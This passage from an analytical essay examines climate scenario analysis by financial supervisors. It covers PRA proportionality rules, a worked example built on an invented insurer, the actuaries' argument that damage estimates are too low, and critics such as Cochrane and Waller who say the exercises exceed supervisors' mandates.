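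The drawback of the second change is that an "appropriate" stand-in could overstate or understate the loss. If Harbour doesn't know which of its houses have flood defences, a conservative stand-in would assume that few do, and any error would probably overstate the loss. The PRA still tells firms that use simpler methods that they may need to calibrate those methods more conservatively.

The PRA settled on a two-step approach to proportionality. Every firm first assesses whether climate risk is material to its business, and firms with greater exposure then do more to manage it. Small firms may use simple tools even for a material risk if they interpret the results prudently. Several respondents asked for a list of minimum actions, but the PRA refused because it wanted firms to scale their work to their own risks. It also replaced "sophisticated" with "mathematically sophisticated" throughout,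 to make clear that a narrative scenario can be as valuable as a quantitative one.

The two steps create a problem because firms usually make the initial assessment with their simpler tools, so their roughest estimate determines whether they make a better one. An insurer whose first attempt leaves out coastal flooding might conclude that it has no material risk and stop there.

Reverse stress testing, which starts from a firm's failure and looks for possible causes, drew 13 responses. Some firms told the PRA that they would learn little from a scenario in which climate risk alone caused them to fail, and that the work would cost more than it was worth. The PRA partly gave way. It expects all firms to do sensitivity analysis, and asks only that those with material climate risks consider adding a reverse stress test.

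That may be a pity, because a reverse stress test can produce a useful answer from very imprecise inputs. Harbour would lose all its capital in a year with £270 million of flood and storm damage, of which it would bear the first £60 million and the last £120 million. This is 80% more than today's once-in-200-years loss, which the vendor's adjustment for 2050 raises by at most 45%. Harbour's directors can therefore see that a once-in-200-years loss in 2050 wouldn't bankrupt the firm, without deciding between 15% and 45%. They would still have to judge how unlikely an 80% increase is, and whether the firm could survive two bad years in a row.

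### Fitting the figure to its use

A range that is good enough for one decision may be useless for another. Täger and Dikau think supervisors have often been too vague about why they run scenarios, with stated aims such as to "identify, assess and understand climate risks". Such an aim doesn't help a modeller choose a scenario.

The PRA now asks firms to start from the purpose of a scenario exercise, and warns that they will probably need a separate exercise for each purpose. In SS5/25, an exercise on business strategy looks at the medium to long term and uses a plausible "central case". One for risk management usually has a short horizon and a severe but plausible scenario. One for setting capital uses a similarly severe scenario over the horizon of the firm's own capital assessment. For risks that are distant or unlikely, the PRA prefers narratives with expert estimates to elaborate models.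 This is sensible, because an elaborate model of such a risk is especially likely to produce falsely precise results.

None of this establishes how exact a firm's figure has to be. One workable test is whether the decision would change if the true value lay elsewhere in the range. Harbour's extra loss in a bad year is between £22.5 million and £67.5 million. The table applies the test to four uses of that estimate.

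| Use | What the estimate has to get right | Is Harbour's range good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Education | How the loss reaches the firm | Yes, and so would a single made-up figure be |
| Strategy | Which lines of business get worse, and roughly how much | Usually |
| Disclosure | The range and assumptions, in a form that investors can compare across insurers | Yes, if Harbour publishes the range |
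| Capital | The size of the loss | No |

Harbour can tell from the range that it has a capital problem, because any increase in the once-in-200-years loss would leave its capital below the requirement after a year with such a loss. But the capital needed to fix the problem could be as little as 19% of its present requirement or as much as 56%. An insurer of this size might raise the lower amount by paying smaller dividends for a few years, but it might have to find a buyer if it needed the higher amount.

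### What an "if" can justify

A conditional figure is enough for some decisions. Harbour can ask its reinsurer what cover above £150 million would cost, draft a plan for the year after a great flood, and agree in advance which events would make it reconsider its business. Täger and Dikau recommend such "red flag" indicators, which would show that the world was moving towards a particular scenario. These steps take little effort and are worth taking even for a future that is merely plausible.

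Spending money is harder to justify because the directors must also estimate how likely the flood is, which the scenario doesn't include. Suppose Harbour could pay £4.5 million for flood barriers that would prevent the whole extra loss. If that loss is £45 million, the barriers pay for themselves on average when the chance of such a flood during their lifetime is above one in ten. At £22.5 million the break-even chance is one in five, and at £67.5 million it is one in 15. A director who puts the chance at one in three should buy the barriers for any loss in that range. One who puts it at one in 50 probably shouldn't, though a cautious director might still pay for them to avoid breaching the capital requirement.

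Supervisors still ask firms to judge how likely scenarios are, even though they say scenarios are not forecasts. The PRA wants firms to assess the relative likelihood of each scenario, and describes the central cases used for strategy as the more likely outcomes. The IAIS wants insurers to consider where a scenario lies in the distribution of possible outcomes. When one respondent worried that boards would have to change their risk appetite because of a single scenario, the IAIS replied that a board should check several scenarios, consider how likely each is, and ask whether its risk appetite suits the most likely ones.

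Ranking scenarios by likelihood, even roughly, is hard to reconcile with the idea that plausibility replaces likelihood. Täger and Dikau warn against labels such as "most likely" or "most central" because many financial institutions might treat a scenario with such a label as a "quasi-forecast" and, by acting on it together, help to bring it about. The supervisors' position is still defensible, because a rough ranking claims much less than a forecast. A board can believe that Current Policies is more likely than Net Zero 2050 without giving either a percentage. But the ranking is still a belief about the future that may be wrong, and a firm that relies on it can't defend it by replying that scenarios are not forecasts.

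### When the figure reaches the capital plan

The defence is weaker now that supervisors want scenario results to have consequences. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, asks insurers with material climate risk to run at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2 °C and one well above it. According to EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise* (2025), the analysis should inform strategy and capital planning.

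In SS5/25, the PRA goes further and says that a firm should hold appropriate capital against a material risk that scenario analysis reveals, if the firm hasn't otherwise reduced it. There is no separate capital requirement for climate risk, but the PRA explains in PS25/25 that it would consider increasing an insurer's requirement if the insurer calculates it with the standard formula and the formula doesn't fit its risks. A hypothetical scenario can therefore lead to an increase in the capital an insurer has to hold.

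The IAIS deals with this most openly. Its application paper urges caution in using scenarios to determine effects on capital, because the assumptions are subjective, there are many variables, and each scenario has a range of possible outcomes. The IAIS thinks the results can still indicate the relative size of the effects under different scenarios. The *Draft Application Paper on climate scenario analysis in the insurance sector* (2023) had proposed that supervisors rely on scenario analysis only in proportion to their confidence in its assumptions. This is a reasonable principle, but Harbour can't work out whether to raise £20 million or £70 million from the relative size of its risks.

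The PRA's main answer is to use shorter horizons for capital. A bank may align the climate scenarios in its capital assessment with the assessment's usual period, which makes the economy of 2050 much less important. It still matters because a change in investors' expectations could cause a loss within one to five years, as the PRA points out in PS25/25, even though the scenario spans decades. To estimate how far bond prices would then fall, a bank has to judge what investors would come to believe about damage in 2050, and the damage function is one of the few things it can consult.

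Supervisors can also reply that all capital figures are uncertain, as the IAIS did when it compared climate scenarios with other models. For example, Harbour's present once-in-200-years loss comes from a simulation of floods that almost nobody alive has seen, and its supervisor still bases capital on it. This point has some force, and critics of climate scenarios seldom address it. The flood model differs from a climate scenario in degree, because the vendor can at least check its model of ordinary floods against each year's claims.

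For everything else, the PRA relies on boards. It expects directors to understand the inputs, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and firms to state the limitations whenever they present results, including in public. These rules are sound, but they work best inside the firm, where a director can question the person who ran the model. An investor who copies Harbour's £45 million into a spreadsheet with figures from 20 other insurers will probably omit the caveats. Publishing only the range would make this harder, but the PRA doesn't require it.

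The caveat that scenarios are not forecasts also doesn't make a scenario suitable for its purpose. Supervisors in several jurisdictions, including Hong Kong, have used NGFS scenarios in what they called climate stress tests. Täger and Dikau object that the NGFS and the Financial Stability Board had acknowledged that these scenarios probably underestimate climate risk. Passing a test based on a mild scenario doesn't show that a bank would survive a severe one.

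## The actuaries' case that the numbers are too low

Actuaries, who calculate how much money insurers and pension funds need to pay what they have promised, have made the most detailed case that climate scenarios understate the danger. Since 2023, Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) has published several reports with climate scientists at the University of Exeter. Both groups support scenario analysis and say supervisors deserve credit for spreading it. They object to the results, which often show only mild harm from 3 °C of warming and sometimes show a better outcome than if the world cut its emissions.

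### Mild losses in a hot world

*The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) collected figures from the public climate disclosures of UK investors. Six investors had estimated how each scenario would change their annual returns, usually up to 2050 or 2060. In the "hot-house" scenario, with at least 3 °C of warming, they expected to lose between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points a year. Three of the six expected to lose at least as much in one or more of the scenarios in which governments act on climate change.

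Annual figures can make a large loss look small. Losing 0.1 points of return a year for 30 years is mild, leaving a portfolio about 3% smaller than it would otherwise have been. But one investor reported a loss of a full point a year for 40 years under hot-house warming, which would leave its portfolio about a third smaller. The sample is also small, as Trust and colleagues acknowledge. All six investors warned that their hot-house figures were probably too low, and three others gave no figures because they thought the methods too uncertain.

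Estimates for the whole economy vary even more. Trust and colleagues compare three for a hot-house world in 2100. Ortec Finance, a Dutch modelling firm, expected a 73% loss of world output, the NGFS expected 18% at the time, and a widely used fossil-fuel scenario showed output growing throughout. Trust and colleagues treat the third as a mistake, which seems unfair because that scenario leaves out climate damage by design so that others can calculate it separately.

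The gap between 18% and 73% is harder to explain away. Much of it comes from the assumption about how long damage lasts. Trust and colleagues compare two damage functions, both estimated from past data, under the same scenario. In one, heat lowers the level of output, and the loss is 2% in 2050 and 10% in 2100. In the other, heat also slows growth, and the loss is 10% in 2050 and 63% in 2100.

### What the damage function leaves out

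Some economists have put the loss from 3 °C of warming at only about 2% of output. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) criticised the methods behind such figures in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*. One method, described in the IFoA's blog post on the 2023 report, assumes that climate change won't affect indoor industries, which removes most of the economy from the calculation. But indoor businesses such as accountancy firms still need electricity and clients who can pay them.

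Models can also understate the damage from food shortages. Agriculture makes up about 4% of world output, so a modeller who multiplies the damage to each industry by its share of the economy would count the loss of half the world's harvest as a 2% loss of output. This method works for small losses because other farmers can fill the gap, but it fails badly for large ones because other industries can't replace food. *New NGFS Scenarios Represent Progress on Climate Risk Implications for Financial Institutions*, by the think tank Carbon Tracker, cites an estimate that the collapse of a major Atlantic current could cut potential wheat and maize output by about two-thirds.

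Such a collapse is a tipping point. Damage functions fitted to past weather don't include tipping points or what people might do after one. Trust and colleagues give the example of the Himalayas, where about two billion people depend on meltwater for drinking and irrigation. Hundreds of millions of them live on low-lying land that the sea may flood at high tide by 2050. If the meltwater dwindled and the sea flooded this land, many people would have to move, which could bring conflict and food shortages to places that had not flooded. The NGFS itself warned that its 18% figure excluded sea-level rise, migration and conflict.

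Many of these harms would also arrive together. LSE's *The missing economic risks in assessments of climate change impacts* (2019) made this point four years before the actuaries did, and it now has some statistical support. Most studies compare a country's growth with its own weather. A country with a bad harvest today can import grain from one with a good harvest, but it may not be able to when the whole world is hotter. Neal (2025) added global weather to the usual statistical models, and the projected loss in 2100 under very high emissions rose from about 11% of world output to about 40%. This is probably the best evidence for the actuaries' view, because Neal got the larger figure from historical data without assuming any catastrophe.

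The usual quadratic curve, which economists fit to only about 1 °C of past change, also keeps the losses small. In a 2017 review of published estimates, Nordhaus and Moffat estimated a loss of 2.04% of income (± 2.21 points) at 3 °C and 8.06% at 6 °C. These figures include an extra 25% for important kinds of damage that the studies left out. At 3 °C the addition is about 0.4% of income, which is very little if it has to cover anything like the events in the Himalayan example.

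Nordhaus and Moffat also looked for a threshold beyond which damage jumps, and found no evidence of one in the existing estimates. This is weak evidence that no threshold exists, because most of the studies used methods that could not have produced one. Economists' damage estimates have risen a little since then. The current version of DICE gives a loss of 3.12% at 3 °C, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026).

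### Working backwards from ruin

Trust and colleagues propose reversing the calculation, as in a reverse stress test. A firm would first change its baseline, comparing each scenario with a successful move to net zero, because the usual baseline, a world with neither climate change nor an energy transition, will never exist.

Next, the firm picks a temperature at which the economy stops functioning. Trust and colleagues suggest a 100% loss of output at 4, 5 or 6 °C, with separate calculations for each. A firm that expects some people to survive and trade could use 80% or 90%. It then joins this point to the present with a logistic curve, which starts almost flat, climbs steeply and levels off near total loss:

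$$D(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(T - T_{50})}}$$

Here $D(T)$ is the share of output lost at warming $T$, $T_{50}$ is the warming at which half of output is lost, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. Trust and colleagues get a loss of about 30% at 3 °C if they assume ruin at 6 °C, and about 80% if they assume ruin at 4 °C.

The last step is to turn temperatures into dates. If the world warms by 0.3 °C a decade, it reaches 3 °C by about 2080. On this basis, Trust and colleagues expect half of world output to be lost between 2070 and 2090, depending on the curve.

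The actuaries would add a written scenario to the numbers. In their example, insurance leaders have said that most assets would be uninsurable at 4 °C. Without insurance, lending and investment stop, and governments lose their tax revenue and can no longer pay interest on their bonds. Harbour Mutual's directors could learn from this that their policies and bonds could fail together, which their calculations don't show because Harbour modelled floods in one scenario and bond losses in another.

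In *Climate Scorpion*, a joint report from 2024, the actuaries also asked for planning based on bad outcomes instead of middling ones. Tim Lenton, an Exeter climate scientist who worked on several of the reports, summed up the request in the University of Exeter's *Actuaries call for policymakers to consider risk of climate ‘ruin’*, saying that policy needs "a best guess about the worst-case". Insurers already work this way when they hold capital against a once-in-200-years loss.

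The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) put the average loss from warming at 4% of US output in 2100, with a 5% chance of a loss of 21% or more and a 5% chance of a gain of at least 6%. A planner who used only the average would miss the large losses that an insurer would normally care about.

Tails are hard to measure, though, because few data bear on them. In 2023 Trust and colleagues quoted an 18% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 4.5 °C. *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the IPCC's estimate of a 5% chance of more than 5 °C. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since together they would imply a 13% chance of warming between 4.5 °C and 5 °C. *Parasol Lost* also presents newer evidence that the warming from a doubling may be near the top of the IPCC's range. Satellites show that the Earth is gaining heat about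 twice as fast as it was a few decades ago, and climate models with low sensitivity don't reproduce this.

*Parasol Lost* takes what may be its most usable figure for supervisors from a paper by the Climate Financial Risk Forum, an industry group that UK regulators sponsor. That paper describes a severe but plausible scenario in which world output shrinks by 15% to 20% over five years. A bank can test its existing loans against that scenario, which it can't do with a collapse in 2080.

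### What 68 climate scientists said

In February 2026 the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, which drew on the judgement of climate scientists to correct the damage functions. According to Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*, Jesse Abrams and two colleagues at Exeter consulted 68 scientists from 12 countries through a survey and workshops, and collected their answers anonymously. The Aurora Trust paid for the work.

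The scientists largely agreed that current damage functions understate the risk. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary from an online research library, explains how the Exeter team turned such judgements into figures. The team combined damage curves of several shapes, weighted them by probability and added limits beyond which the economy collapses. They estimated a loss of 44% to 88% of output at 3 °C and recommend that the NGFS report it as a range.

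The scientists' main complaint was that economists usually tie damage to the average temperature of the whole planet, while people suffer from particular heatwaves and floods. One of the Exeter team's examples is the Texas winter storm of 2021, which cost about $195 billion but barely changed the global average temperature. Because it was a cold spell, it is better evidence that extremes are expensive than that warming will bring more of them. Down To Earth's *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume* reports the team's other example, which is more convincing. Two hurricanes struck Puerto Rico in 2017 and another in 2022, before the island had recovered, and each left the power grid weaker for the next.

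Supervisors have reason to be cautious about the survey's range of 44% to 88%. Climate scientists are experts on what 3 °C of warming would do to rainfall or ice sheets, but not on how quickly firms and governments adapt. Those who already thought the models were wrong may have been keener to take part, and Carbon Tracker had been calling for a steeper curve since before the survey. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2022) found that methods based on asking experts give the most pessimistic estimates, and the survey's result fits that pattern.

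The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) surveyed 738 economists, who also expected major losses of output and slower long-run growth.

A more basic flaw is that the range looks too narrow. Its top is only twice its bottom, yet according to Altiorem's summary, the uncertainty at 3 °C is as much as fourteen-fold. If that figure is right, we should hesitate to rule out a loss of 20%. The Exeter team seem well aware of the general danger of false precision. According to the University of Exeter, they think supervisors should make the financial system resilient rather than try to price climate risk "with precision".

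### The charge of exaggeration

Other critics think supervisors' numbers are too high. The Bank of England's 2021 exercise included a scenario in which the world was 3.3 °C warmer by 2050. Net Zero Watch, a British group that campaigns against net-zero policies, called on the Bank to withdraw its report. In *Bank of England used false data and discredited scenarios*, the group objected that the Bank's scenario had much faster warming than even the IPCC's most extreme emissions scenario implies, and that most experts consider the IPCC scenario very unlikely.

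Net Zero Watch is right about the date. Even *Parasol Lost* treats 3 °C by 2050 as a low-probability outcome that would need both a very sensitive climate and a further acceleration of warming. But the Bank of England used that scenario to test physical risk, not to predict warming. The other two scenarios in its *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* are mainly about transition risk. The exercise covered only 30 years, and the worst physical damage would come after that, so the Bank moved conditions from later in the century into the period before 2050.

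This is a reasonable way to run a test, but it may overstate the losses, even for a world that eventually warms by 3.3 °C. If that warming arrives decades early, homeowners and governments have decades less to build flood defences. People also tend to repeat the date with the figure, so someone who reads that insurers would face a certain loss "by 2050" may not learn that the Bank chose 2050 for convenience.

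Net Zero Watch also accused the Bank of misreporting a study of tropical cyclones. The Bank had written that the most intense storms would become more frequent, but the study's authors were divided on this. If the accusation is correct, the Bank made an ordinary mistake that exaggerated the danger.

The NGFS and the Financial Stability Board admit that such exercises may understate the risk, and Net Zero Watch's criticism is compatible with that. The speed of warming and the damage from each degree are separate steps in the calculation, so the Bank could have set one too high and the other too low.

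Better evidence of exaggeration comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) tested damage functions against past economic growth. They started with the IMF's old five-year growth forecasts, which did not account for changes in the weather. They then added the damage that each function implied for the actual weather between 2011 and 2019, and checked whether the forecasts became more accurate.

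The best damage functions reduced the average error slightly, by up to 6%. The most severe ones implied that several countries' economies should have shrunk when they grew. Emmerling and colleagues conclude that these severe functions probably overstate near-term damage. Using the functions that did best, they estimate that warming since 2010 had made European output about 1% lower by 2023.

They don't think this refutes the long-term projections. The world had warmed by only about 1 °C on average in their data, so a curve that is nearly flat today and rises sharply at 2.5 °C would easily pass the test. Still, a bank that uses a severe function to set capital over the next five years could well overestimate its losses, even if the actuaries are right about 2080.

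### Knowing the direction of an error without its size

The actuaries say the loss estimates are too low, and also that climate change involves deep uncertainty. Critics might ask how anyone can know a figure is too low without knowing the right one.

In principle, the actuaries can claim both that the numbers are too low and that nobody can say by how much. If a bookkeeper adds up a firm's bills and then finds three more whose amounts are illegible, the total is certainly too low, by an unknown amount. The costs of tipping points and migration are like the amounts on those three bills.

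The argument also requires that the effects left out of damage functions be losses on balance. If some of them would reduce losses, it is harder to know whether the estimates are too low or too high. One such omission is future adaptation, which the NGFS says would reduce losses but require large investment. In a world 3 °C warmer, adaptation seems unlikely to outweigh all the other omissions, but this is less clear for the next ten years.

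Trust and colleagues called the NGFS's estimate at the time, a loss of nearly 20% by 2100, a "conservative lower bound". That was too strong. An estimate that omits some losses is a lower bound only if it doesn't overstate the losses it includes, and estimates of those losses ranged from 10% to 63% depending on the damage function. It would be more careful to say that any given damage function gives lower losses than it would if it included tipping points. That is very probably true, but a supervisor can't tell from it whether 20% is too low.

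### How precise is a curve drawn from ruin?

The actuaries warn firms against "spurious accuracy", so their own curve should meet the same standard. As a reverse stress test, it has a weakness that Harbour's didn't, because Trust and colleagues start from the temperature at which society fails, which nobody knows to within two degrees. Harbour started from its own capital, which it knows exactly.

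Knowing the ruin temperature is not enough to determine the loss at 3 °C, because the firm also has to choose how steeply the curve climbs. The table compares a quadratic curve with three logistic ones. A logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, so "ruin" here means a loss of 99%.

| Curve | Loss at 1.4 °C (about today) | Loss at 2 °C | Loss at 3 °C | Loss at 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, fitted to Nordhaus and Moffat's 3 °C estimate | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2% | 8% |
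| Ruin at 6 °C, with the actuaries' 30% at 3 °C | 2.3% | 6.5% | 30% | 99% |
| Ruin at 6 °C, but half of output lost at 4.5 °C | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| Ruin at 4 °C, with the actuaries' 80% at 3 °C | 2.3% | 14% | 80% | almost 100% |

The second and third curves give the same result for ruin, but at 3 °C the second gives 30 times the loss of the third. The third curve's loss there is even smaller than the quadratic curve's. Carbon Tracker is right that other curves fit the past data as well as the quadratic one and imply much larger damage, but an equally good fit is not evidence that the steeper curves are more accurate.

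The dates depend just as much on the choice of curve. If the world reaches 3 °C of warming in 2080 and keeps warming by 0.3 °C a decade, half of output is lost by about 2066 on the last curve, 2095 on the second and 2130 on the third. The actuaries' window of 2070 to 2090 is therefore too narrow for their own assumptions.

None of this counts against the curve as Trust and colleagues first presented it. They said that the ruin point was their choice, tried several values, and reported losses from 30% to 80%. A board that asks "what if half the economy were gone by 2080?" is openly making an assumption and may learn from the answer.

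The figure becomes misleading when people repeat it without the assumption behind it. *Planetary Solvency* (2025), a later joint report, contained the same 50% and the same two decades. In *An Economist’s Dire Forecast*, an Inside Climate News interview with Lenton, the presenter introduced the figure as a finding of the report. By 2026, *Parasol Lost* was describing a 50% drop later in the century as a possibility that "our economic analysis shows". Readers would naturally take this for a measurement, but the 2023 figure came from choosing a ruin temperature and drawing a curve to it.

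Other researchers have since applied the curve to individual companies. *Quantifying firm-level risks from nature deterioration* (2025) uses a logistic damage function, citing Trust and colleagues among its sources, and increases the damage by 28.9% once a tipping point is crossed. Because the shape of the curve is itself a choice, 28.9% is the kind of precise figure the actuaries had warned about.

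## The case that climate exercises exceed a prudential supervisor's mandate

Some critics accept the climate science and don't particularly object to damage functions, but think the exercises go beyond a bank or insurance supervisor's mandate (the objectives and powers the law gives it). Even if the actuaries are right that warming could destroy half of world output after 2070, it doesn't follow that the supervisor should be asking about it.

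This objection combines three claims that can be held separately. Critics say that climate change won't cause serious losses within the few years a supervisor can oversee, that singling it out draws attention away from more dangerous risks, and that the real aim of the exercises is climate policy, which belongs to legislatures. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued all three before the US Senate's banking committee in March 2021. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, made milder versions of the first two claims in Madrid in May 2023 and did not discuss other people's motives.

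### Five years

Cochrane (2021) argues in *Testimony on financial regulation and climate change* that something counts as a risk to the financial system only if it could make banks as a group lose so much, so suddenly, that they use up their reserves and capital and their short-term lenders run. Losses to an oil company's shareholders don't count. Cochrane thinks regulators can look about five years ahead at most. Banks failed in 2008 because of mortgage investments they had made in 2006, and in his words "trouble in 2100 will come from investments made in 2095".

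He argues that the climate will not change unexpectedly within five years. In *A Convenient Myth*, a longer Hoover Institution essay from late 2021, he points out that the sea will rise by about two centimetres in that time. Weather did damage worth 0.18% of world output in 2020, down from 0.26% in 1990. Output fell by about 10% in the Covid recession, so unexpected weather damage would have to be about 50 times the 2020 level to match that fall.

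Cochrane doesn't expect a crisis from the energy transition either. He thinks crashes come from exciting new industries, such as radio and cars in 1929 or technology companies in 1999, and never from dying ones. Old industries also tend to have little debt. By his figures, Exxon had $157 billion of common stock and only $19 billion of short-term debt, so a collapse in its value would hurt shareholders far more than banks.

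Waller (2023) argues in *Climate Change and Financial Stability* that a risk threatens financial stability only if it arrives soon enough for borrowers to break outstanding contracts and the losses are large enough to affect the wider economy. He doubts that climate change meets either condition. He cites a study of US disasters by Blickle, Hamerling and Morgan, which found small or insignificant effects on banks' performance. Detroit lost two-thirds of its population after 1950 without endangering the financial system, and Waller asks why a slow exodus from the coast should be different.

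He takes one possibility more seriously. If insurers left a region all at once, house prices there could fall almost overnight, leaving banks with loans against homes worth much less. He answers that large banks already pass a harsher test. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed that property prices fell by more than 25% across the country. In that scenario, the banks lost nearly $100 billion on property loans and half a trillion dollars elsewhere, and their main capital ratio fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, still more than double the minimum.

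This is a good argument about large American banks, and supervisors who want separate climate exercises for them should answer it. After Cochrane made the same case in a commentary, the economists Karl Schmedders and Rick van der Ploeg tried to answer him in Project Syndicate, arguing that the scale of the problem should make regulators reconsider how far ahead they look. Keeping warming below 2 °C would mean leaving about 80% of coal reserves, half of gas reserves and a third of oil reserves in the ground. They also doubt that only investors would bear the losses, since China got 61% of its electricity from coal in 2020 and India 71%.

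Those reserves are worth a great deal, but Cochrane's argument is about speed. If governments take 30 years to close the coal mines, a bank that makes five-year loans can stop lending to them long before they close. Schmedders and van der Ploeg also reply to the worry about unforeseen tipping points by citing economists' work on them, including Nordhaus's DICE model, but this is not very reassuring given Pindyck's criticism of that model's damage function.

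A better reply is that some financial regulation already looks more than five years ahead. A life insurer that sells a pension to a 60-year-old may still be paying it 35 years later, and it can't raise the price in the meantime. Its supervisor has to judge whether the insurer has set aside enough money, which depends on assumptions about death rates and bond defaults in the 2050s that are also very uncertain.

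For banks, Waller's main evidence on timing is an estimate by Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl that US banks' assets repriced after 4.23 years on average between 1997 and 2013. But some assets may reprice much later than the average. A bank would have the same average if 88% of its assets repriced after 1.4 years and the other 12% were mortgages fixed for 25 years, and those mortgages could all be on homes in a flood plain.

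A bank also can't necessarily exit a loan when the loan reprices. The 4.23-year estimate comes from research on interest-rate risk, where a loan reprices when its interest rate resets. A floating-rate mortgage may reprice every year while the bank remains exposed to the same house for decades, and the bank generally can't raise its margin because flood risk has increased. For climate risk, the relevant period is how long the bank is committed to the borrower and the property, which the estimate doesn't measure.

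### Small losses that ruin a firm

Cochrane sets the threshold at a crisis like that of 2008, but many supervisors have a lower one. The PRA's expectations on climate risk rest on its primary objectives of promoting the safety and soundness of the firms it regulates and securing appropriate protection for insurance policyholders. A firm can fail without noticeably affecting the economy. In its bad year, the invented insurer Harbour Mutual faces £195 million of claims. This is less than 0.01 per cent of British output, but it would leave the insurer short of the capital it needs.

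On this view, a loss to a firm is the supervisor's business whatever caused it. A bank supervisor who worries about loans to steelmakers doesn't have to decide whether tariffs, cheap imports or a carbon price will cause the losses. Cochrane's evidence about world output has little bearing on this argument, and Waller's evidence applies mainly to large banks, whose loans are spread over a continent.

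Kevin Stiroh, a former Federal Reserve adviser, argues in *Community banks need supervisors' help in assessing climate risk* (2026) that floods, wildfires and tornadoes threaten small banks more than large ones because small banks' business is local. He wants supervisors to do more to help them measure the danger. A small bank might have $50 million of capital and $500 million of loans, $200 million of them in one valley where a flood leads a fifth of borrowers to default. If the houses were insured, the bank might lose 10% of each defaulted loan, or $4 million in total. If insurers had left the valley the year before, it might lose 40%, or $16 million, which is nearly a third of its capital. The same loss would be a tiny share of a national bank's capital.

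But the case for looking at single firms doesn't automatically justify a scenario for 2050. An insurer like Harbour reprices every year, so its most urgent climate question is whether today's flood model is already out of date. The valley bank mostly needs to know which borrowers are insured and whether they will be able to renew. Critics who say supervisors look too far ahead have a point about firms like these, even though climate risk is plainly material to them.

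### Whether climate crowds out other risks

Waller said that "risks are risks" and that he saw no reason to focus on one set in a way that crowded out the others. He distinguished shocks, which nobody can predict, from vulnerabilities that supervisors can monitor, such as too much debt, overpriced assets or a dependence on short-term funding. The Federal Reserve's capital stress test follows this approach. It specifies a deep recession and a fall in asset prices but not what caused them, because a bank needs the same capital regardless.

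Cochrane argues, more aggressively, that regulators' choice of climate over other risks shows they are being dishonest. He says they largely ignore the risks of a pandemic that kills 10% of people, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a default by the US Treasury, and a cyberattack that wipes out every account at Citibank. Even after 12 years of stress tests under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law that followed the 2008 crisis, he says, they had not considered the possibility of a pandemic.

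The complaint about selection is partly fair. A supervisor who requires a climate scenario for 2050 but none for a war over Taiwan should be able to explain why. Some can, at least partly, because the EU's insurance rules name pandemics as well as climate change. Climate also doesn't seem to dominate the work of global standard setters. The Basel Committee's *Work programme* for 2025 and 2026 has four themes: the Basel III capital rules, risk and resilience, digital finance, and liquidity. When the committee's members met in May 2026, they also discussed conflict in the Middle East and how advanced AI models might help hackers (Basel Committee, 2026).

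An agenda for central bankers is weak evidence about what happens inside a bank, where the same few people may have to write the climate report and monitor the loan book. The PRA has tried to limit the burden by letting firms put climate risks into their existing committees and risk registers. It is hard to know whether that is enough, because Waller and Cochrane both infer from limited time that climate work has displaced other work, and neither offers evidence that it has.

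Waller's approach also works better for some shocks than for others. Unemployment hurts nearly every bank through the same channels, so its cause hardly matters. But two banks can have identical debt, funding and property prices on their books even though only one lends on a flood plain. A supervisor who monitors general vulnerabilities would rate them the same, and would need to ask about flood risk to tell them apart.

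### More capital against everything

Cochrane's alternative is for banks to finance themselves with much more equity, which is money from shareholders that the bank doesn't have to repay. Equity absorbs losses from a hurricane or a war equally well, so regulators wouldn't need to foresee the shock and would have no excuse for favouring one industry over another. He admits that this is boring work and that banks hate it.

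In the Hoover Institution essay, he writes that a dispassionate search for unusual risks would be a good idea, but he finds it absurd that a bank would then rank every loan by its exposure to a Chinese invasion and adjust its lending to match. He thinks the sensible response to a risk nobody can quantify is a larger capital buffer.

This is probably the critics' best proposal, and Schmedders and van der Ploeg don't discuss it. Like a buffer set at a round number, it avoids most of the false precision in climate scenarios. But it is hard to reconcile with Waller's argument. Waller is reassured by how much capital the large banks had left after the 2022 stress test, whereas Cochrane told the Senate that the system was "far too leveraged" and had come through 2020 only because of another huge bailout. If Cochrane is right, the stress test is a poor reason to be reassured about any risk, including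 climate.

Suppose the PRA dropped climate scenarios and instead told every insurer to hold 50% more general capital. Harbour already has the £180 million it would then need, and it would survive the bad year in the 2050 scenario just as it would survive an equal loss from a fraud or an epidemic. But its directors might never notice the £45 million gap in their reinsurance. Buying cover for that gap would probably be cheaper than holding that much extra capital for decades against a once-in-200-years flood. An insurer in a dry inland city would also have to raise 50% more capital, even though it will never have such a flood.

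A uniform capital ratio can encourage riskier lending. If a mortgage on a flood plain pays more interest than one on a hill but requires the same capital, a bank has a reason to prefer it. Regulators could fix this by requiring more capital for the riskier mortgage, but then they would again have to estimate flood risk.

A supervisor could, however, require enough capital for unforeseen losses and still ask firms to look for the ones they can foresee. Cochrane's proposal is a good reason not to base capital requirements on a scenario for 2050, but a weaker reason not to run the scenario at all.

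### Climate policy by another route

The accusation about motives rests partly on supporters' own statements. Cochrane quotes the NGFS's stated goal, to "mobilize mainstream finance to support the transition toward a sustainable economy". He argues that because financial regulators have no power to mobilise finance for causes they like, they pretend to have discovered a risk. He thinks their real concern is that finance endangers the climate by funding fossil fuels.

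His constitutional point doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. He asks readers to imagine a president who can't get Congress to act on illegal immigration, so he tells bank regulators to make banks freeze the accounts of customers who can't prove their legal status. Everyone would see this as an abuse. If supervisors may use bank rules to pursue a climate policy that the legislature has refused to pass, the next government can use the same rules to pursue a policy its opponents will hate.

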